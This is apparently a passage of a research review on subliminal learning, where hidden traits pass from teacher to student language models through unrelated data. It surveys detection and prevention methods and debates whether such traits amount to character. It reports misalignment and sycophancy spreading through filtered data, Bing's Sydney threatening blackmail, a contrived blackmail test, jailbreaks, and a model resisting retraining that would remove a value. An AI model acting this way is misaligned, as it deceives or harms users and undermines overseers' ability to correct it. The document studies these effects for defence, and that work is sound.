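3. Build the answer sentence by sentence. In each round, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best partial prompts, and keep the four that best predict 256 training examples.

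Hu and colleagues tested the method on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, running it five times for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". A model given the recovered prompts named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the real prompts and 5% under Qwen's default prompt. Relative to the default, the recovered prompts also reduced the loss by about three quarters as much as the real prompts did.

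Seven other prompt-search methods never named the animal. LARGO, the earlier method SALVE builds on, named it in 17 of 20 runs. Most of SALVE's success on this task therefore comes from having the model put a soft prompt into words, and the sentence-by-sentence search adds little.

SALVE also worked on preference data that Hu and colleagues had selected to encourage flattery or misalignment. It was run three times for each of five models. An auditing model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change behaviour, and another model checked the guesses against the real trait. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt from which the auditing model could usually guess the trait. It could almost never do so from prompts recovered from randomly chosen preference data, so false alarms were rare. However, the prompts can include invented details,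 such as a warning about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery.

A developer can use this method without knowing the trait or having access to the teacher, so it is the most practical detection method here. Because it also finds traits that fail to transfer, a positive result does not mean training on the data will be harmful. A negative result is also inconclusive, because one prompt can describe only the most prominent effects of a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets that researchers had built to contain a trait, and they do not fully understand why models can describe soft prompts.

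### Comparing gradients with known trait directions

The gradient of the loss shows how a model's internal activations would have to change to make the training data more likely. If the data carry a trait, this change might point toward the trait's steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by averaging the gradients over each teacher's number lists and comparing the result with the steering vectors for several animals.

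For Gemma 2B teachers biased with steering vectors, the average gradient clearly matched the correct animal, and the match was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. When teachers were biased with a prompt instead, neither model's gradients revealed the animal. Blank and colleagues did find a weak match with a prompted teacher, but they used a different model and kind of vector, and they subtracted the gradients on neutral numbers.

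Hadley and Gultepe also compared the activations themselves, which revealed nothing about the animal even for steered teachers. The gradients contain more information, but using them requires a list of candidate traits. When they tried to read the animal directly from the gradients, the most strongly promoted words were unrelated to it. Hadley and Gultepe concede that they could not have identified the trait without already having the right vector, so the method might help a developer check for a particular danger but is poorly suited to finding an unknown one.

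### Limiting drift during training

Liu and colleagues tried to stop a known trait from developing instead of searching for it beforehand. They used a fixed set of questions and answers to distinguish a model with the trait from one without it. During training, changes in the probabilities of these answers give a single number, d, that estimates how far the student has drifted toward the trait. They then added a penalty to the loss:

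penalty = λ [max(0, d − upper limit)² + max(0, lower limit − d)²]

The penalty is zero while d stays between the limits. If d moves outside them, the penalty pushes the student back, with a strength set by λ. The table shows how often students displayed the trait.

| Model and trait | Base model | Ordinary training | Training with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
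| Qwen2.5-7B, owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, malicious answers | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |

The Qwen students lost almost no accuracy on the number task. A simpler penalty, on any departure from the base model's outputs, lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it reduced malicious answers by the same amount. Liminal training uses this simpler kind of penalty. Penalising only movement toward the trait leaves the student freer to learn its task.

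The Llama results are less encouraging because there was almost no misalignment for the limits to prevent, and the limits reduced accuracy by about four points in the animal experiments. The drift estimate is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. It ended very close to zero in the malicious Qwen students, yet 6.4% of their answers were still misaligned, so some of the misalignment had developed in ways the estimate did not measure.

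As with gradient comparison, the developer must specify the trait in advance. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the limits would hold over longer training, when a student might acquire the trait in another way. Liminal training only delayed the transfer in digit classifiers.

### Why the location of the signal matters

In June 2026, Madl compared three cases and argued that no single audit can detect every kind of subliminal transfer, because different traits depend on different parts of a network.

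In small digit classifiers, the trait passes through the internal layers, and an auditor can predict whether a student will acquire it from the direction of the student's first training step. Given one student that will acquire the trait and one that will not, this test ranks them correctly 99.7% of the time.

In language models, a preference for a single word depended mostly on similar output vectors. Transfer was about as strong between separately trained models, so measuring the student's first step did not reliably predict it. The measurement worked well in one Pythia model but no better than chance in a Qwen model. After training, however, the preference was easy to find. Madl compared the student's word probabilities with those of control students and looked for the most unusual increase. This distinguished students with a trait from those without more than 99% of the time, and the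 trait word was among the five most suspicious words in all 32 students tested from each of two model families. He could then remove the preference by editing that word's output vector, with little effect on the rest of the model.

The third trait was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Madl measured how much more the student agreed with false claims and subtracted the corresponding change for true ones, so that a general habit of saying yes would not count. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities with words such as "yes" and "wrong" left out of the loss, but still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. The trait was mainly in the internal layers. The word scan detected a change, but there was no single word to edit, and removing the most suspicious words did not reduce the sycophancy. Storing the weights at lower precision during training greatly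 weakened the transfer of single-word preferences but hardly affected sycophancy.

Misalignment resembles sycophancy more than a favourite word, so a word scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the data won't transmit it. But because Madl's training prompts contained claims for the student to agree or disagree with, the experiment does not show that sycophancy would pass as easily through unrelated data. His models were also small, with about one to four billion weights.

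Madl's argument also doesn't rule out every audit of behaviour. Hu and colleagues later used a method called SALVE to recover readable descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment by examining the training data instead of the finished student. They used selected preference data rather than a teacher's probabilities, so SALVE might not have worked on Madl's students.

### Retraining with an aligned teacher

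A developer can also try to correct a student without identifying what is wrong with it. Askin and colleagues misaligned models by training them on harmful replies, then trained them on general requests with the help of an aligned teacher. All three training methods brought misalignment close to the base model's level. Ordinary fine-tuning on good replies to almost any one of the 12 kinds of request had a similar effect. An aligned teacher could correct a student even when supplying probabilities for the same harmful replies that had misaligned the student.

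Alignment therefore transferred more completely than misalignment, perhaps because the original models had extensive safety training and the harmful fine-tuning was narrow. However, the misaligned models had learned from openly harmful text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about students that became misaligned through filtered data. The developer also needs a teacher known to be aligned, but a teacher that became misaligned through filtered data might pass the usual checks.

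## What the findings show about where a model's character lies

A person's character is a set of dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways, that hold across different situations and last over time. This definition also fits language models because it concerns behaviour, whether or not a model feels anything. A student model that answers "cat" whenever someone asks for its favourite animal has a disposition, but whether it has a character depends on how widely and reliably it shows such dispositions.

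Subliminal learning offers an unusually clean way to study where a model's character lies. Researchers choose a trait, give it to a student model through data that never mentions it, and compare the student with a control that differs in almost nothing else. Researchers who accept the same measurements still disagree about what they imply. The trait might be a property of the weights, a property of one of the many characters the model can play, or a habit too shallow to count as character.

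### Weights, numbers and prompts

Ethan Hadley and Eren Gultepe come closest to holding that a trait lies in the structure of the weights rather than in the content of the data. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, they describe the data in number lists as "on its own meaningless" and informative only because the teacher and student share the same accidental connections. Their main evidence is that random noise in the shared weights strengthened transfer. It is more direct evidence that the same lists affect different students differently. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, for example, lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher affected a Qwen student far more than a Llama student.

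A book code works in a similar way. "Page 212, line 3, word 7" refers to different words in different editions, so the message is useless without the right book. The book contains the word, but the numbers determine which word is meant. The particular numbers also matter in subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating a teacher's lists affected transfer much more than the seed for training the student, so two sets of lists from the same teacher can differ considerably in their effect.

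Tang and colleagues provide the main evidence against a purely weight-based view. Lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared preserved much of the transfer in Pythia and some of it in OLMo, and some preferences passed weakly between the two architectures. The frequency result is the weaker objection, because a student that learns to write certain numbers more often must still have something in its weights that links those numbers to dogs. But if every such link were an accident of one model's weights, Pythia's numbers should have had no consistent effect on OLMo's preferences. At least some links must be common to both models, perhaps because both learned from similar text.

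A more basic problem with locating the trait in the weights is that the teacher and student can share a disposition that has a different source in each. A teacher that prefers owls because of its system prompt has exactly the same weights as the model without the prompt. Its preference depends on a few sentences of text and on the weights that determine their effect. The student has no such prompt, so its preference depends on changed weights.

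They may share a pattern of internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced a method for finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to the summary of this research in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), adding one of these vectors brings out the trait, and system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all shift a model along the same vector. The steering vectors that Blank and colleagues found in teachers and students look like a small-scale case of this. But a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than sycophancy, and the vector account has so far held best in Qwen models, so the parallel is only suggestive.

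A model's answers also don't fully show what it can pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using invented documents, and varied only how the documents expressed the preference. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' answers showed about as much bias, but their students acquired much less of the preference. First-person statements gave the teachers a stronger preference than third-person statements did, but reduced transfer to the students. The students in these tests learned from the teacher's probabilities for ordinary text, so the difference must lie in those probabilities.

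### A repertoire of characters

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic hold that a model's character is selected from many. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate the people and fictional characters in its training text. Suppose, for example, that in a story Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Later training selects and refines one character from the many the model can imitate. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant, and it is the one users mostly deal with. They don't claim to have originated the idea, which other writers had put forward since 2022.

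On this view, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. Someone who slips security flaws into code unprompted is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in general. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way. If the request explicitly asks for insecure code, the same reply is no longer evidence of malice, and training on it no longer produces broad misalignment. The view also applies to models that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. That was true in the 1880s, when a writer might also have used those names.

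Studies of models' internal activity give further support. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Another study found a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters, and the same direction exists in models that have only been pretrained. Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased, because features from pretraining could be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to notice them more often.

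Subliminal learning seems to fit the idea of a repertoire, because the traits that pass to a student are mostly ones that a steering vector can already bring out in the base model. If training only selects from what the model can already do, a preference it cannot express should not transfer. But Blank and colleagues, who found this pattern, explain it without characters. In their account, steerability measures how well the model represents a concept, not whether its repertoire includes an owl-loving character.

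Tang and colleagues question whether steerability explains much. In Pythia-160M, it was strongly associated with transfer, but the association was no longer detectable after they adjusted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. A stronger preference in the teacher may simply transfer more easily. But the adjustment could also hide a real effect of representation. It may be easier to make a teacher prefer a well-represented animal, and that stronger preference may then pass more easily to the student. In that case, adjusting for the teacher's preference would remove the effect being tested. Tang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and their analysis cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation.

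A model's repertoire of characters limits only which traits become visible. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, student models also learned random vectors, which corresponded to no character and produced no noticeable trait. Training can evidently add a shift outside any repertoire, but whether that shift changes behaviour in a recognisable way seems to depend on what the model learned earlier.

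Research outside subliminal learning provides better evidence that earlier training shapes the effect of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. As with the number lists, the same data affected different models differently, but here the difference came from meaningful text rather than chance differences in their weights.

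### Whether numbers can select a character

The persona view has difficulty explaining how number lists transmit traits, because no reader could judge what sort of character would continue "145, 267, 389" with "412, 533, 654". Engels and Nanda (2026) accordingly list subliminal learning and persona selection as separate hypotheses in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which examines why traits survive when developers remove objectionable examples from supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies).

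Engels and Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, studied three traits of a Gemini model that had been through only this kind of fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The last two came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training replies. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies removed these traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher. This is useful evidence that traits pass from teacher to student in something close to real development. How they pass is still unclear, because Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data were responsible. The replies were ordinary text, which could carry mild versions of a trait or clues about a character as well as a subliminal signal.

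The persona view can be extended to numbers, although none of these researchers proposes it. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of the view in which fine-tuning works like weighing evidence. The model begins with many hypotheses about who is writing, and each training example strengthens those that made the example more probable. These probabilities are the model's own, so an example can favour a hypothesis even if a human reader sees no connection between them. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the writer loves owls, and each number list is 1% more probable if the writer does. After 1,000 lists, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, to roughly 2 to 1 in favour. A different model would assign different probabilities to the same lists, so training on them might not change its odds that the writer loves owls.

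The calculation shows how meaningless lists could add up to strong evidence, but two findings count against this account of what happens in training. First, Amjith and colleagues used teachers that hate cats as well as teachers that love them. The hypothesis that best predicts a cat-hating teacher's lists is that their writer hates cats, so the students should have come to hate cats too, but most acquired the subject of cats without the hatred. Second, transfer depends on the LoRA rank and the learning rate. If a model simply weighed the evidence in its data, there would be no reason for different preferences to transfer most readily at different ranks. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence on fine-tuning in general.

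Another explanation is possible. Certain nonsensical strings of text can make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think such a string exploits a fault in the underlying network and distorts its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting drunk would change how a character in a story behaves. They doubt that the model treats the string as evidence that the Assistant would comply. Training on number lists could cause a similar distortion. If so, the persona view would still describe how the student's new trait appears in its behavior, but would not explain how the numbers produced the trait.

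Tang and colleagues' main experiments used models that had never been trained to play an Assistant, and the students still acquired their teachers' preferences from lists of numbers. The preference therefore cannot have been part of an Assistant character, although the students could have learned it as a trait of some other imagined writer. Students can also acquire abilities, such as counting letters, that are hardly changes of character. Persona selection therefore explains the transfer of broad traits such as malice better than it explains transfer through unrelated data in general.

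### Habits that depend on the prompt

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning "a fragile artifact" of training settings and context. One of their student models named the wolf almost every time when its prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and almost never when the prompt identified it as Qwen. Their argument is about how robust the effect is rather than about character, but a preference for wolves that disappears when one sentence changes looks more like a conditioned habit than part of a stable personality.

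Others also describe language models in general as inconsistent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of advanced AI. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, a page in the book's online supplement, argues that current models are not coherent across contexts. The clearest example it gives is jailbreaks, prompts that can make a model ignore rules it normally follows. Anthropic describes models' traits as "highly fluid". Its examples include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego called Sydney that declared love for users and threatened them with blackmail.

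On the persona view, a more charitable reading of the wolf result is that the preference might belong to the character called ChatGPT, though no study of subliminal learning makes this argument and the results with other prompts fit it poorly. The eagle preference also transferred well when the prompt was nonsense about a ceiling fan, which does not name or describe anyone. Still, an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite shows that a trait can belong to a named character and appear only when the model plays that character. Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had not trained on any examples of such answers.

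A trait that depends on a prompt may still be a disposition. A person may be patient with children and short with colleagues, and both can be lasting facts about that person. But the wolf student lacks stability across situations, the part of the definition that separates a character from a collection of habits.

If the wolf preference is disqualified for being narrow, so is much of what developers deliberately train into models, including some of the traits they most want. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A trait that appears only in certain contexts can still do harm in them. Lindsey gives investigations of unwanted behaviour as one reason for the team's current work, and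 these often depend on finding which features of the context led a model to act as it did.

### Evidence that a trait spreads

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that narrow training can affect more than the behavior it targets. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, the director of Truthful AI and a co-author of the first paper on subliminal learning, says that apparently ordinary training can change a model's broader personality, values and goals, and that stronger models are more vulnerable to this than weaker ones. Subliminal learning can transmit this misalignment, since students of misaligned teachers gave bad answers to questions unrelated to numbers. In the original experiment, however, they did so less than a tenth of the time, so the tendency was broad but much too weak to amount to a consistently malicious character.

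Trained preferences can also appear outside the format in which a model learned them. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user announces a coin toss. Heads means a problem about dice, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops during the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model from which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made typically gave each outcome about an even chance. A preference acquired in training as an assistant had therefore affected what the model wrote for the user. Nobody in these studies ran the same test on a student model that had learned to prefer owls from numbers, though it would be an easy way to see whether that preference also appears outside the assistant's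 turn.

Blank and colleagues offer a smaller piece of evidence for breadth. They remark that a student that prefers cats will never name the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely everywhere, the student should sometimes give that answer. Tang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since their students' new preference was much stronger in sentences about favourite animals than in arithmetic or general knowledge, where the animal's name would be out of place.

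The remark about the least favourite animal is weaker evidence than it seems. Blank and colleagues mention it in passing, without rates, and a student that never gives this answer may only be answering as its base model would, as the cat results of Amjith and colleagues suggest. When Amjith and colleagues used students to guide an image generator, they also tried four prompts about a loved animal and four about a hated one, such as "The animal I hate the most." The table shows how many percentage points more often cats appeared with the students than with the original model.

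| Student's teacher | Prompts about a loved animal | Prompts about a hated animal |
|---|---|---|
| Loved cats | +16.5 | +25.2 |
| Hated cats | +7.8 | +15.1 |

Students of cat-loving teachers produced many more cats even when the prompt asked for a hated animal, and the increase was larger than for students of cat-hating teachers. This would be expected if the students had mainly picked up cats as a subject. However, the image generator is a separate network that may respond much more to "animal" than to "hate", so the result does not directly test the students' attitude toward cats.

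A teacher's attitude to a subject sometimes transfers, as it did for crimson. Students of crimson-hating teachers rarely named crimson as their favourite colour, but even they gave it a higher log-probability than the base model did. The subject itself seems to transfer fairly reliably. Most papers call the result a preference, but the usual question about favourites isn't enough to establish that.

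### Values acquired without reasons

A student that has learned a value from number lists never encountered a reason for it, so one might object that the value is not the model's own, however reliably the model acts on it. Philosophers have long debated this objection about people. Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that someone secretly brainwashed into new values does not act on them autonomously, even if a person who had developed the same values normally would. Harry Frankfurt, in *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), held instead that the origin of a desire does not matter if the person identifies with it.

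The disagreement depends on the difference between how someone acquired a value and the role it plays now. None of the studies of subliminal learning applies this distinction to models, so what follows is extrapolated from their designs.

Subliminal learning is a very clear case of acquiring a trait without reasons. The filter removes anything that could count in favour of cats, and the method doesn't depend on whether the trait is good. Much the same procedure can pass on a liking for owls, a tendency to give malicious answers or a meaningless random vector. Someone who agrees with Mele could point out that the student had no opportunity to consider the value before acquiring it.

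The problem with this argument is that it applies to nearly everything else about a model. Nief and colleagues' base model sometimes named the wolf before any training on numbers, though nobody had given it reasons to like wolves. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning also change weights by gradient descent, without requiring the model's agreement. If a model's values are its own only when it has accepted them through reasoning, then very few of them are, and values learned from numbers are like most others in this respect.

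It is also unclear whether a value instilled by training would belong to the network or to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, even if attributing them to the network is doubtful. A character's traits always come from outside the character. Hamlet's indecision is his even though he did not choose it. On this view, it would be odd to deny that a value belongs to the Assistant just because training put it there. However, the comparison with fiction does not show that the Assistant has values in the sense that matters for autonomy.

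The role a value plays now is a more promising test, because researchers can measure it. A value that plays a real part in a model's character should affect its choices as well as its answers to direct questions, and should carry some weight against other values. It should also lead to further preferences. For example, Marks and colleagues point out that because the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests, one can predict that it will not want to be retrained to comply with them. Researchers could similarly test whether a student that names the cat as its favourite animal would choose a task about cats over a similar one about dogs, or object to training that would remove the preference.

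The experiments on subliminal learning mostly test how a model acquires a trait. They closely control where the trait comes from, then measure it by asking for a favourite animal in a single reply. The tests with loved and hated animals and the questions about misalignment go somewhat further, because they show whether a trait affects other kinds of answers. They do not show whether the student would weigh the trait against anything else or keep it after hearing an objection.

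Research on alignment training suggests that how a model acquires a value is connected to the role that value plays in its behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often insufficient. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, as did training on richer descriptions of its overall character. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how it should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training text. These results concern how far good behaviour spreads, and Anthropic draws no conclusion from them about whose values they are. But they suggest a testable version of the objection, that values acquired without reasons tend to stay narrow and poorly connected to the rest of a model's behaviour.

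Emergent misalignment is evidence against a strict form of that hypothesis. Insecure code contains no argument for harming people, yet training on it can change a model's behaviour in many unrelated conversations. Reasons may help a value spread without being necessary. A direct test would be to give two copies of one model the same preference, one through number lists and the other through text that argues for it, and adjust the training until both copies name the favourite equally often. Any remaining difference in how the preference affects their other choices would be due to how they acquired it.
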